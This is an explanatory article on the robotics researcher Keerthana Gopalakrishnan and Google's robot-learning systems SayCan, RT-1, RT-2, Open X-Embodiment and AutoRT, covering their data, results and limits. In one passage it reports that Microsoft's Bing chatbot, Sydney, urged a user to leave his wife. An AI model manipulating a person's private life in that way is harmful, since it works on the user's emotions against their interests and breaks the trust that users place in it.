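# Keerthana Gopalakrishnan on the prospects of general-purpose robots

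## Who Keerthana Gopalakrishnan is and how her team trained robots

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan is a robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She works on general-purpose robots, which can do many different tasks in places they weren't built or trained for. Her work is part of embodied AI, the wider field of AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. Since 2022 she has argued in talks, interviews and posts that one learned model will eventually run such robots. Her argument grew out of two systems she helped build at Google that year. SayCan used a language model to choose a kitchen robot's next action, and RT-1 turned camera images into the robot's movements.

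She studied at Carnegie Mellon University and the Indian Institute of Technology, and by 2022 she was a member of Robotics at Google, the research group behind both systems. *AI for Robotics*, a handbook she published with Imran in May 2025, lists her as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on robot manipulation and on Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. Her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes the 2025 paper on Gemini Robotics, the robot models that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced that March.

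Gopalakrishnan worked on both early systems as part of large teams. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the SayCan paper, has 45 authors and credits her with infrastructure for training manipulation skills at scale. She had a larger part in *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which has 51 authors. She worked on its network design, infrastructure, evaluations and writing, and is one of the paper's three contacts.

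### From one program per task to one model

For decades engineers programmed robots one task at a time. A factory arm can weld the same seam all day because someone has measured where the seam will be, specified the tool's path, and tuned a controller that corrects the arm when it drifts. This works as long as the parts keep arriving in the same place. If a part moves or the job changes, engineers have to redo much of the work, and people move things around in a kitchen all the time.

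Machine learning at first replaced the hand-written rules, but researchers still typically gathered a dataset for one task, or a narrow group of tasks, and trained a model that was good for little else. The alternative is to train a single model on examples of many tasks at once, so that what it learns about gripping a can from one instruction also helps with the next. Language and image researchers had already taken this approach with foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Robotics researchers hoped that robots trained this way would generalise, succeeding with objects, places or movements absent from the training data.

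Laboratories could train language models on the enormous amount of text that people had already put on the web. Nobody had kept a similar record of how a robot arm moves, instant by instant, as it opens a drawer. Such data had to come from physical robots running in real time, and it was tied to an embodiment, the particular body that a model controls. Gopalakrishnan's Google Research staff page lists a 2023 paper on robots that learned to sort rubbish in three office buildings. The team spent 24 months and used 23 robots to gather 9,527 hours of experience for that one job.

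In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox, because people usually expect the adult tasks to be harder.

### SayCan: what would help, and what is possible

By early 2022 language models could produce a sensible plan for cleaning up a spill, but the plan might call for a vacuum cleaner in a room without one. Ahn and colleagues addressed this by giving the model a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", and using two separate scores to choose among them.

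The first score comes from the language model. It writes no free text here. It computes how probable each skill's description is as the next line of a plan that answers the user's request. The second comes from a value function, a network that estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete a skill from where it now stands. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, largely in simulation. An attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward is in principle the chance of success. SayCan multiplies the two:

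P(skill advances the request) ∝ P(skill is the right next step, given the request) × P(skill succeeds, given the scene)

The formula treats a failed skill as making no progress. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, and the system adds that skill to the text of the plan and scores the skills again. This repeats until "done" has the highest product.

Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the robot can see a cola can in front of it but no sponge. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

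| Skill | Language model's score | Value function's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Pick up the cola can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would close its gripper on empty air. Using the product of the two scores, it looks for a sponge first. Once a sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, the highest score at the next step.

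Not all of the working system was learned. The team manually rescaled the value function for picking, so that a raw value of 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. "Put down" always scored 1.0 and "done" always scored 0.1. The robot also had the objects' locations in advance and drove to them using a conventional route planner.

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 requests, with three human raters judging each plan and performance. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot carried out 74% of the requests. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. When the team removed the language model and fed the request straight to the robot's control network, the robot completed none of the requests. The robot also performed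 better with a stronger language model. It completed 74% of the requests with PaLM, Google's largest at the time, and 61% with an older model called FLAN.

Language could not make up for poor physical skills, though. When the team added drawer skills, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. The team named the range and reliability of the underlying skills as the main bottleneck. They had trained those skills on 68,000 demonstrations that people recorded by teleoperation, which means steering a robot remotely. The robots had also made 276,000 attempts on their own, from which the team could keep only about 12,000 successes.

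### RT-1: from pictures to movements

RT-1, published in December 2022, was designed to address that bottleneck. RT-2 succeeded it within a year, and Gemini Robotics came later, but much of Gopalakrishnan's early case rests on RT-1. In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Mother of Robots Keerthana Gopalakrishnan of Google Robotics*, she explained that SayCan ran slowly and broke a request into short steps, while RT-1 ran faster and carried out each step.

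RT-1 takes in an instruction and the last six camera images. An image network, adjusted by the instruction, reduces each image to 81 pieces of information, and another module compresses those to eight per image. The resulting 48 pieces go into a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which outputs a movement as 11 variables. Seven control the arm (position in three directions, three angles and the opening of the gripper), three control the wheeled base, and one switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping.

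The team divided the range of each variable into 256 equal bins so that the Transformer could treat movement like text. For example, if a variable ranged from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide. The model predicts a bin number for each variable as it would predict a word. Each number is called an action token and stands for one part of a movement. RT-1 produces a full set of tokens about three times a second, using a new image each time to correct its movement.

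The model had to be small to run at that pace. People took two to four seconds over the same tasks, and to keep up the network had to produce each output in under a tenth of a second. RT-1 has 35 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Gato, a general model that DeepMind had published earlier in 2022, had 1.2 billion and took 1.9 seconds per output on the robot.

The team used imitation learning, in which a robot learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. At each moment of a demonstration, the model assigns probabilities to the possible bins, and training raises the probability of the ones the operator chose. Each operator stood within sight of a robot and moved it with two virtual-reality controllers, in sections of mock kitchen that the team called robot classrooms. Software selected each instruction and the changes the operator should make to the scene,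 which kept the dataset balanced. In 17 months, with 13 robots, the team collected about 130,000 episodes covering 744 instructions. In the interview, Gopalakrishnan roughly estimated 50 steps an episode and 11 tokens a step, which comes to about 70 million action tokens. She said this was far smaller than the datasets for language and images.

Brohan and colleagues counted every pairing of a verb with its objects as a separate instruction, so "move pepsi can near orange" and "move apple near paper bowl" are two. The 744 instructions varied mostly in their objects, since 713 of them used one of four kinds of action (picking things up, moving one thing near another, putting things into containers and taking them out).

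The team compared RT-1 with two earlier designs, Gato and BC-Z, the second of which had supplied the control method for SayCan. They trained all three on the same data and shrank Gato so the robot could run it.

| Test (success, %) | RT-1 | Gato | BC-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions seen in training | 97 | 65 | 72 |
| New instructions | 76 | 52 | 19 |
| Added clutter ("distractors") | 83 | 43 | 47 |
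| New backgrounds | 59 | 35 | 41 |

The 97% is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from more than 200 tasks. The clutter score comes from 30 tasks and the background score from only 22, so a single trial shifts the background score by more than four points. For new instructions, the main text gives 21 tasks and an appendix gives 53, but the published percentages are consistent with 21. These instructions were new only in that they recombined verbs and objects the model had already encountered. For example, it might have practised picking up a sponge but never moving the sponge near an apple. The lowest score, 59%, came from tests with patterned tablecloths and unfamiliar kitchens, the kind of change a robot would encounter in any home.

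Long chores were a harder test because errors compound. A robot that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish ten steps about 74% of the time, and at 90% per step, it will finish about 35% of the time. The team gave SayCan 15 chores of around ten steps each. With RT-1 controlling its movements, the robot completed 67% of the chores in both the kitchen its classrooms copied and a different kitchen. With BC-Z, it completed 53% in the first kitchen and 13% in the second.

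Brohan and colleagues also tested whether RT-1 could learn from other sources of data. They added 518,000 simulated episodes of picking up objects that the real robot had never handled. Real-world success with those objects rose from 23% to 87%, while success with familiar ones fell by two percentage points. Then they mixed in 209,000 grasps by a Kuka industrial arm picking objects out of a bin. Bin-picking success on RT-1's own robot rose from 22% to 39%. A model trained on the Kuka data alone scored zero on RT-1's robot, so the Kuka data helped only when combined with that robot's own data.

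The authors acknowledged that RT-1, which learned by imitation, might never do better than the people it copied. They also said that it could not produce a motion it had not seen, that its tasks called for little dexterity, and that it was unsuitable for interaction with humans.

### Variety against quantity

Every demonstration took an operator's time, so the team wanted to know what sort of data was worth collecting. They shrank the dataset in two ways. In one, they kept all the instructions but capped the demonstrations of each at 200, 100 or 50. In the other, they dropped the quarter of the instructions that had the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the data.

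| Instructions kept | Data kept | Seen instructions (%) | Average of the three generalisation tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97 | 73 |
| 100% | 51% | 71 | 50 |
| 100% | 37% | 55 | 46 |
| 100% | 22% | 59 | 29 |
| 75% | 97% | 86 | 54 |

Removing a quarter of the instructions hurt generalisation nearly as much as removing half of all the data, and Brohan and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quantity. The comparison supports them, but it included only one narrowed dataset, and most of the loss from narrowing came from a single test. Success amid clutter fell from 83% to 42%, while success on new instructions fell only from 76% to 67%. On familiar instructions, halving the data did more damage than narrowing it. Quantity still mattered a great deal, so a team that wanted a robot to work in unfamiliar kitchens would need both more data and more variety.

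## Her case up to mid-2023 that robots would improve with more data

Before her team published RT-1, Gopalakrishnan was already arguing that AI needs experience in a body. Her essay *Embodiment is Indispensable for AGI* appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 7 June 2022, according to the listing in GreaterWrong's *Robotics*. Some researchers at the time thought that training ever larger models on more data would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). A friend at OpenAI had asked her whether AGI would need a body at all.

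Part of her answer follows from her definition of AGI as a system at least as good as a human in every respect. A system that writes papers but can't cook doesn't meet that definition. She acknowledged that other definitions would give other answers. Her economic point doesn't depend on the definition. She wrote that a purely digital AI would do little for construction, farming, mining or almost any other industry older than the internet.

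She also considered the strongest argument against her view, that a model might learn from images and text alone, with no robot data, and still operate any robot as well as a person steering it. She doubted this because the model would have to translate what human bodies do into movements for a very different machine. If it studied only other people's actions, it would also never find out what happens when it acts differently, so it would not learn to correct itself. A person learning to surf, for example, has to take account of their own agility. Simulation offered some practice, but she noted that skills learned there did not yet carry over well to physical robots.

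A commenter under the essay replied that language models had already advanced much faster than people who thought bodies were important had expected, and asked for a cheap experiment to settle the matter. RT-1 soon supplied some evidence on simulation. Brohan and colleagues found that adding simulated data improved the robot's success with objects it had practised with only in simulation. It also raised success from 7% to 33% when the robot had to use skills it had never tried on those objects, even in simulation. Simulation had therefore become more useful than her essay suggested, but only alongside a large set of real demonstrations.

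### The sponge and the fire hose

On 13 December 2022 Gopalakrishnan and her colleague Kanishka Rao published a blog post announcing RT-1, the work of Brohan and colleagues. They wrote that robotics had fallen behind language and vision because robot data was scarce and too uniform, and because the models that could learn from a large dataset were too slow to control a robot in real time. RT-1 was their answer to the second problem. Everyday Robots, the company that supplied the robots, lists the post in its own announcement, *RT-1 a new leap in robot learning at scale*, under a title that calls RT-1 a "data sponge". In its review of 2022, Google Research similarly described turning robot learning into "a scalable data problem".

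She made the full argument in spring 2023, in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz. He quoted a recent lecture in which she had placed robotics somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 was largely a much bigger version of GPT-2 trained on more text, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 couldn't. Her comparison implied that robotics already had a working method and could make its next advance by scaling it up. In the interview, she described that method as using Transformers for control, language for human instructions, and foundation models for reasoning.

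She thought her field had more or less solved its algorithmic problems. RT-1 was a good "sponge" that could absorb whatever data the team gave it, and her group was building better ones. They now needed a "fire hose" of data, and building it was one of her main projects at Google.

As evidence she pointed to RT-1's results, which showed no sign of levelling off as the dataset grew. The published figures support this, since generalisation was still improving when Brohan and colleagues went from half of their data to all of it. But their largest dataset was less than five times the size of their smallest, which is a narrow range from which to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase. She also said that nobody had yet solved the transfer of skills from human video to robots, and that this would be very important to solving robotics. That is an algorithmic problem, so her claim that the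 algorithms were nearly done holds only for learning from robot demonstrations.

### How much data RT-1 had

Robots could borrow some of what they needed from the web, she said, because planning a meal is much the same for a person and a robot. The shortage was in actions. Her estimate for RT-1's dataset works out as:

130,000 episodes × 50 steps × 11 tokens = 71.5 million action tokens

This is a rough figure. Picking something up took only about 30 steps, and opening a door took more. Some of the tokens also carried little information, because RT-1 never moved its arm and base at the same time.

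OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text, according to its 2020 paper on the model. That is about 4,200 times as many tokens as the robots' data contained. The ratio gives only a sense of scale, because a piece of a word and a piece of a movement don't hold the same amount of information. The 13 robots and their operators had taken 17 months to record their data, and at that pace they would have needed almost 6,000 years to record 300 billion tokens.

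Data collection was slow because every robot needed a person to operate it. Labenz divided the episodes by the working days in the project and got 367 a day, or about 28 for each robot. Doubling the daily total would take twice as many robots and operators. Gopalakrishnan said that teleoperation data grows only linearly with the number of people. She added that robots are expensive and that few organisations could run a collection effort on this scale, which she thought put Google in a unique position.

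### Two ways to get more

Her first proposed solution was for robots to collect data on their own. She said building 50,000 robots was "just a question of money". If each gathered data as fast as an RT-1 robot did with its operator, they would reach 300 billion tokens in about a year and a half. Foundation models could start the process by controlling robots on tasks nobody had demonstrated, perhaps after a little extra training. Labenz compared this with his work on language models, where he keeps the successful outputs and trains on them again. Her team was already running robots that moved around the office, proposed tasks and practised them, an approach her group later published as AutoRT.

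But robots that practise alone fail a lot. SayCan's team could keep only about 4% of the attempts its robots made on their own. The Kuka data is more encouraging. The Kuka arm had gathered its grasps without a human operator, and nobody had recorded which objects it picked up, so Brohan and colleagues labelled every episode "pick anything". They converted the movements to the format of their own robots and mixed one part Kuka data with two parts of their own. This produced the improvement in bin-picking described earlier. Even crudely labelled data from a different machine could help, though the robot still failed at most of its attempts.

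Gopalakrishnan wanted to pool data from more kinds of robots. In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she suggested adding a token that identifies the robot. The model would predict 11 variables at each step when given the token for RT-1's robot, and perhaps 24 when given the token for a robot dog. Each new joint would only add another variable to predict.

Her second solution was to have robots learn from videos of people. To make a robot as good at basketball as an NBA professional, she would have it watch all the games already recorded, rather than have someone steer it through thousands of games. She would then add some reinforcement learning and a smaller amount of data from the robot itself. The size of the dataset would no longer depend on the number of operators, since people had been filming themselves cooking, cleaning and playing sport for years.

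A video doesn't record actions in the form a robot needs. It shows a hand closing around an egg, but not how hard the fingers press or what command would produce the same grip in a machine with two fingers. When Labenz asked whether ordinary side-on footage would be enough, Gopalakrishnan said that easy tasks could be learned by watching but harder ones needed practice. She could watch her mother make an omelette and mostly succeed at it herself, but watching the basketball star Kobe Bryant would not let her play like him. She had also argued in her 2022 essay that demonstrations by others are not enough, but in 2023 she put more weight on how far watching could take a robot before practice began. She mentioned forthcoming work on the problem but gave no results to support this half of her case.

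### From 500 tasks to 5,000

Gopalakrishnan said that going from five tasks to 500 was quite hard, but that going from 500 to 5,000, and then to 50,000, would be easier. She thought the early difficulties were about finding a method that works, and the later ones about scale and distribution. In the same answer she said that RT-1 should work in a new Google kitchen, since Google's kitchens resembled each other, down to the heights at which things stood. She doubted it would work in Labenz's house, where almost everything would look different from its training images.

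These two statements are compatible because one is about adding tasks in familiar surroundings and the other is about doing the same tasks somewhere new. A household robot needs to do both, and RT-1's results were much weaker on the second. In one test, Brohan and colleagues took the robot to a real office kitchen and gave it tasks at three levels of difficulty. The published percentages are consistent with eight trials at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third.

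| What differed from training (success, %) | RT-1 | Gato | BC-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter layout and lighting | 88 | 63 | 38 |
| The above, plus unfamiliar clutter | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| The above, plus new objects, settings or locations, such as near a sink | 50 | 0 | 50 |

There were so few trials that one more failure would change any of these figures considerably. But RT-1's results fall at each level, and at the hardest level it did no better than BC-Z, the older design. Someone else's home would differ from the training kitchen in all of these ways at once. The evidence therefore supports her doubt about Labenz's house more than her optimism about 5,000 tasks, which no one on her team had yet attempted.

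Her optimism also makes sense only if a robot that has learned 500 tasks can learn the next one from far fewer demonstrations, or from none. RT-1's dataset averaged about 175 demonstrations per instruction. At that rate, 5,000 instructions would require about 875,000 demonstrations, which would take the same fleet nine and a half years to collect.

She gave two reasons to expect this. The first was that a cook combines a limited number of skills, so 100 skills would be enough for a great many meals. Three different skills can be chosen from 100 in 161,700 ways, ignoring order. The second was her group's progress with unfamiliar objects. RT-1's early work on skills used only 17 objects, and going from 17 to any object was hard. Her group had since collected a little data on about 100 objects and added a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. The model could find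 an object in the camera image even if the robot had never handled it, and she said the combination worked reasonably well. Both reasons apply best to things a robot can already do in some form. Combining skills and recognizing new objects don't teach a robot new movements, and errors still compound over a long chore.

### What she expected robots to become

Labenz asked whether, within the decade, homes might have robots that could do the dishes or put away children's toys. "Oh, absolutely," Gopalakrishnan replied. She didn't name a year, a price or a number of homes. She thought such a robot would run on one model that was good at many things, much as the same person can cook, clean and talk to their children.

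At the time her team still used two models. PaLM-E, which Google published the week of the interview, had replaced SayCan, and RT-1 still controlled the movements. Gopalakrishnan expected a single model to replace both, because planning and movement depend on each other and training them separately gives a worse result. A larger model would reason better but respond more slowly. She had once believed that a robot must run its model on board, but by 2023 her team was running its larger models on a separate server with an acceptable delay. She hoped faster chips would eventually allow large models to run on the robot itself. Once the robot was in a home, a little further training could teach it the household's schedules and preferences without sending private data to a large company.

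She expected robots to become more valuable as AI took over knowledge work. She reasoned that if software can write code and draw pictures, physical work will be scarce and its price will rise. She cited truck drivers in the United States earning $200,000 a year and people in San Francisco earning $95 an hour to sand boards. These examples are weak evidence, because the first figure is far above what most American truck drivers earn and neither shows that AI had pushed wages up. Her reasoning could still be right, but in early 2023 it was a prediction about a future labour market.

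Her predictions about robots' bodies were more specific. Laboratories had started with one arm bolted to the floor and then put the arm on wheels. She expected two arms on wheels next, with a camera at human height, then legs, and eventually hands with five fingers. Cost partly explained this order. The arm was the most expensive part of her team's robot, so a second one would nearly double the price, and there was little reason to buy it while software could barely control the first. She now thought the software had improved enough for hardware to become the limit.

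She favored a human shape because people had built kitchens, cups and cars to fit human bodies, and because most videos of skilled work show human hands. Legs would let a robot climb stairs or step over a kerb, but it would have to balance during every task and could injure someone if it fell. Wheels were good enough for most indoor work, so she left legs for later.

### Releasing robots before they are finished

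Gopalakrishnan thought companies should release robots before they could handle everything, use people to deal with the failures, and reduce human help as the models improved. She cited self-driving cars as a precedent. By early 2023 they were earning money in San Francisco and requesting human help when they couldn't proceed on their own, although critics had said they would never cope with every rare situation.

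The plan is appealing because customers pay for the robots while the developers keep improving them. Its cost depends on how often the robots need help. If a robot needs a person for 20% of its working time, one helper can look after at most five robots. If that falls to 2%, one helper could in principle look after 50, though in practice the number would be lower because several robots might need help at once.

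The plan also requires a robot to know when it is out of its depth, preferably before it drops something. She illustrated the danger with a simple calculation. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and gets 1% of them wrong makes a mistake every ten seconds:

10 decisions a second × 0.01 = 0.1 mistakes a second

A robot that made three decisions a second, as RT-1 did, and got 99% of them right would make a mistake about every 33 seconds. If mistakes were independent and any one of them ruined the task, a 50-step episode would succeed only about 60% of the time. RT-1 did much better on familiar tasks, partly because a robot that looks again after every movement can correct small errors. Gopalakrishnan was concerned about the errors a robot can't undo. She said that a chatbot can give a wrong answer and do no harm, but a robot with a bad plan may break something or injure someone.

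She described several layers of protection. Before a robot attempted a task, a language model checked whether it was safe and polite, and whether the robot was physically able to do it. For example, a one-armed robot should decline a job that needs two hands, and ask for help with hot coffee. The team also cleaned its demonstration data, so RT-1 had few dangerous movements to copy. At the lowest level, ordinary program code stopped the robot from running into things, whatever the models output. She likened this to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove before the brain has time to think.

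These layers could fail when the robot's description of a scene was incomplete. Gopalakrishnan was once filming a robot with her phone while it planned its next task. The system detected the phone and proposed to pick it up and put it on the table, because its description didn't mention that she was holding it. A language model can't reject a task because of something missing from the description it receives. The collision code might not have helped either, since picking something up requires contact. She thought better descriptions would solve this particular problem. Touch was another weakness, because the gripper could sense how hard it was pushing against something solid but lacked the finer feedback needed for a soft tomato.

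Gopalakrishnan called herself "fairly an accelerationist" and wanted to build AI fast, "but also safely". She thought these aims support each other, because a product that doesn't do what people want is a bad product. Her example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had recently urged a user to leave his wife. She thought it was useful that this had happened in public, since it made everyone think about how to build a better chatbot. Her argument is weaker for rare accidents, which may not show up until many robots are in use, than for faults that customers notice. She accepted that there was some chance of AI going badly wrong, but wasn't very worried about it taking over. She said that if machines became smarter than people, she would rather merge with them than try to prevent them from existing.

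She also worried about who would benefit. Models learn from data in which some people appear far more often than others, and she said that a robot would understand an instruction to go to David but not one to go to Keerthana. She feared that AI would increase inequality, because large companies would need fewer workers and few organisations could afford to train the biggest models. She hoped that open-source developers such as Stability AI and Hugging Face would counter this, but by her own account that was harder in robotics. Her team had released RT-1's code publicly, but an outside laboratory would still need the robots, operators and months of data collection that she had described as Google's advantage.

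## What she said by 2024 about the limits of web knowledge

In early 2023 Gopalakrishnan thought that robots could learn to plan from the web but would need other sources to learn much of their movement. Over the following year she co-authored three related papers. RT-2 trained one model on both web data and robot data. Open X-Embodiment pooled robot data from many laboratories, and AutoRT sent robots around offices to collect their own.

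In December 2023 she gave a keynote at a robot-learning workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with Montserrat Gonzalez Arenas, a co-author of RT-2 and AutoRT. The programme entry, Gopalakrishnan and Gonzalez Arenas (2023), *Keynote Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Montserrat Gonzalez Arenas*, lists the research focus as scaling robotics and building general-purpose intelligence in the physical world. She gave a much fuller account in April 2024, when she and her colleague Ted Xiao discussed the papers on The Cognitive Revolution's *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind*. A year earlier she had placed progress in robotics between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Xiao thought it was now closer to GPT-3.

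### RT-2: movements written as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained PaLI-X and PaLM-E, two vision-language models that could already answer questions about pictures, to output robot movements as well. The largest of the resulting vision-language-action models had 55 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as RT-1.

RT-2 kept RT-1's method of dividing each part of a movement into 256 bins, but it wrote the bin numbers as text. The model receives a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to complete a task, such as picking up an apple. It outputs eight numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One number controls whether the task ends, six move and turn the gripper, and one sets how far the gripper opens. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team used those. PaLM-E didn't, so they repurposed its 256 least-used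 tokens. When the robot needs a movement, the software allows only valid action tokens, so the model can't output a sentence instead.

Further training on robot data alone would have made the models lose some of what they had learned from the web, so Brohan and colleagues mixed web images and text into every training batch. Robot demonstrations made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. This mixing raised the largest model's average success in unfamiliar conditions from 52% to 63%, but raised that of a 5-billion-parameter version only from 42% to 44%. The smaller version scored 9% when trained from scratch, so size alone did not explain RT-2's results.

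The robot demonstrations came from RT-1's dataset. In the table, the harder tests used more unusual objects, more varied backgrounds, or an office desk instead of a kitchen sink.

| Test (success, %) | RT-1 | RT-2 with PaLI-X | RT-2 with PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier / harder | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier / harder | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
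| New environments, easier / harder | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Average of the six unfamiliar tests | 32 | 62 | 62 |

Web training did not improve success on familiar tasks, but it nearly doubled success on unfamiliar ones. The PaLI-X result is the more reliable evidence, because PaLM-E's earlier training had included robot images that may have resembled the test scenes. Both versions still failed about two thirds of the time at the office desk.

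The robot could also follow instructions that depended on ideas absent from its demonstrations, such as pushing a can on top of a picture of a heart. On a set of such tests, the PaLI-X version of RT-2 had an average success rate of 60%, compared with 17% for RT-1. Gopalakrishnan's favourite example was asking the robot to move a can to the sum of one plus two. Arithmetic was one of RT-2's weaker areas. The team tried four such instructions five times each, and the two versions of RT-2 succeeded in 25% and 35% of the trials.

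### What the web could not supply

Gopalakrishnan concluded that RT-2 could apply movements it had already learned to new concepts from the web, but could not produce new movements. This did not surprise her, because movement data and the physics of grasping different objects do not "quite exist on the internet".

Brohan and colleagues reported the same limit. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding towels. A smaller version, trained to push blocks around a table, went to a pen when asked to push it, but the pen rolled off the table. The team thought the cause was too little variety of skills in the robot data, and suggested that videos of people might help.

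RT-2 didn't test that remedy, since its web data was still images and text. Her conclusion is therefore well supported for such data, but it leaves open how much a model could learn about movement from video. She still expected video to help, as she had in 2023.

Another project, PIVOT, made the boundary less clear. The team drew numbered arrows on a camera image and asked a vision-language model with no robot training which one the robot should follow, then drew new arrows around the chosen one and asked again. The model often gave useful directions. Gopalakrishnan took this as a sign that such models "already know a lot about robotics", and that researchers should collect the data that best fills the gaps. Xiao was surprised by the result too, but said that PIVOT performed far worse than RT-2. Choosing a direction is also much easier than controlling what happens when the gripper touches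 something.

She thought RT-Trajectory, a model that follows a line sketched over the camera image, might offer a way round the shortage of movements. A person can draw a path that the robot has never taken, with coloured marks to show where it should close or open its gripper. She guessed that about 20 kinds of contact, combined with many different paths, would cover most of what she does in a day. If so, robots would need to practise far fewer distinct skills than there are household tasks. She offered no count to support the figure. A sketch also doesn't specify how firmly the robot should hold an object such as a tomato.

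### One model for many robots

Movements could also come from other robots. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. They trained their models on data from nine of those kinds, all robot arms, because the collection was still growing when they ran the experiments.

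The team adjusted only roughly for the differences between robots. They used one camera view from each dataset and converted every movement to seven numbers for the gripper. They did not align the directions, so the same seven numbers could move two robots quite differently.

They then trained a model with RT-1's design on the shared data and called it RT-1-X. It beat the laboratory's own model at four of five laboratories with small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. The results differed for robots that already had a lot of data. RT-2-X, in the last column below, is the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 trained on the shared data.

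| Robot and test site (success, %) | Laboratory's own method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, shared data | RT-2-X, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 13 | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 13 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google's robot | not tested | 92 | 73 | 91 |

Sharing data made the small model worse at all three sites. The large model did better than single-dataset RT-1 at Stanford and about as well at the other two sites, but it had also been trained on web data, so the table doesn't show how much data from the other robots helped.

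In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues gave Google's robot tasks that appeared in the WidowX data but not in the robot's own data. RT-2 succeeded at 27% of them and RT-2-X at 76%. When the team removed the main WidowX dataset from the training mixture, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 43%. On the earlier tests with new objects, backgrounds and environments, however, RT-2 and RT-2-X performed about equally, at 62% and 61%. Data from other arms had widened the range of tasks the robot could do, whereas Gopalakrishnan said that web data had not widened its range of movements. Web training was still necessary, since a smaller RT-2-X without it scored zero on the WidowX tasks.

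She said that people used to think of every robot and its data as quite different, but that after this project they saw robots as only about as different as English and Chinese, with similar concepts expressed differently. The results support her comparison for one-armed robots with simple grippers. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledged that they did not study robots with very different sensors or ways of moving.

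In 2023 she had suggested using a token to name the robot. Xiao explained that the new models received no such label and had to infer which robot they were controlling from the camera image, for example from the angle of the view. He therefore didn't expect them to work on a robot they had never encountered, though he thought a description of the robot and its controls might help later models do so.

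Gopalakrishnan also observed that much of the pooled data showed robots picking things up and putting them down, because each laboratory had independently chosen the same tasks. She concluded that the laboratories could have collected more varied data with the same effort if they had divided the work. The open data partly addressed her earlier concern that few organisations could afford to collect any, though she said outside groups still had trouble running and adapting the largest models.

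### AutoRT: collecting data under written rules

With AutoRT, her team tried to get that variety from its own robots. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) credit her with work on every part of the project and list her and Alex Irpan as its two contacts. She said the team started by assuming that it might already have what it needed to solve robotics, and asked what would happen if it greatly expanded the data.

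Each robot drove to a place with objects in it, and the system then went through four steps:

1. A vision-language model described the scene and named five objects, for example soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.
2. A language model proposed tasks that the robot could try with them.
3. A language model checked the proposals against a robot constitution, the written rules that also guided the previous step. It rejected unsuitable tasks and matched the others to a way of carrying them out.
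4. The system picked one of the accepted tasks at random. A teleoperator, RT-2 or a hand-written program for picking things up then attempted it.

The constitution began with general rules adapted from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots from harming people. Safety rules required the robot to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Other rules described its body, including its single arm and lifting limit. A user could also add a request, such as collecting gardening tasks.

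Over seven months the team used 53 robots in four buildings, with more than 20 running at once. One person could supervise three to five mobile robots. The team recorded about 77,000 episodes covering more than 6,650 instructions, nearly nine times as many instructions as in RT-1's dataset. But the hand-written program produced 95% of the episodes, and it succeeded only 21% of the time. Teleoperators succeeded in 82% of their episodes but recorded 3,060, or about 440 a month, compared with more than 7,600 a month by RT-1's operators.

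RT-2 succeeded in 4.7% of 936 attempts, down from an average of 62% on unfamiliar laboratory tests. Ahn and colleagues attributed the drop to more complicated surroundings, different objects and the need to drive to them, and they used RT-2 less often as a result. This was a serious problem for Gopalakrishnan's plan for robots to collect their own data, because a robot that fails 19 times out of 20 produces few examples worth imitating.

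Adding the new data to RT-1's training helped a little. Success at picking things up from unfamiliar heights rose from none of 24 attempts to three, and at wiping from one in ten to three in ten. The new data had only about 12 episodes per instruction, compared with RT-1's 175, so the model had few examples of each task to learn from.

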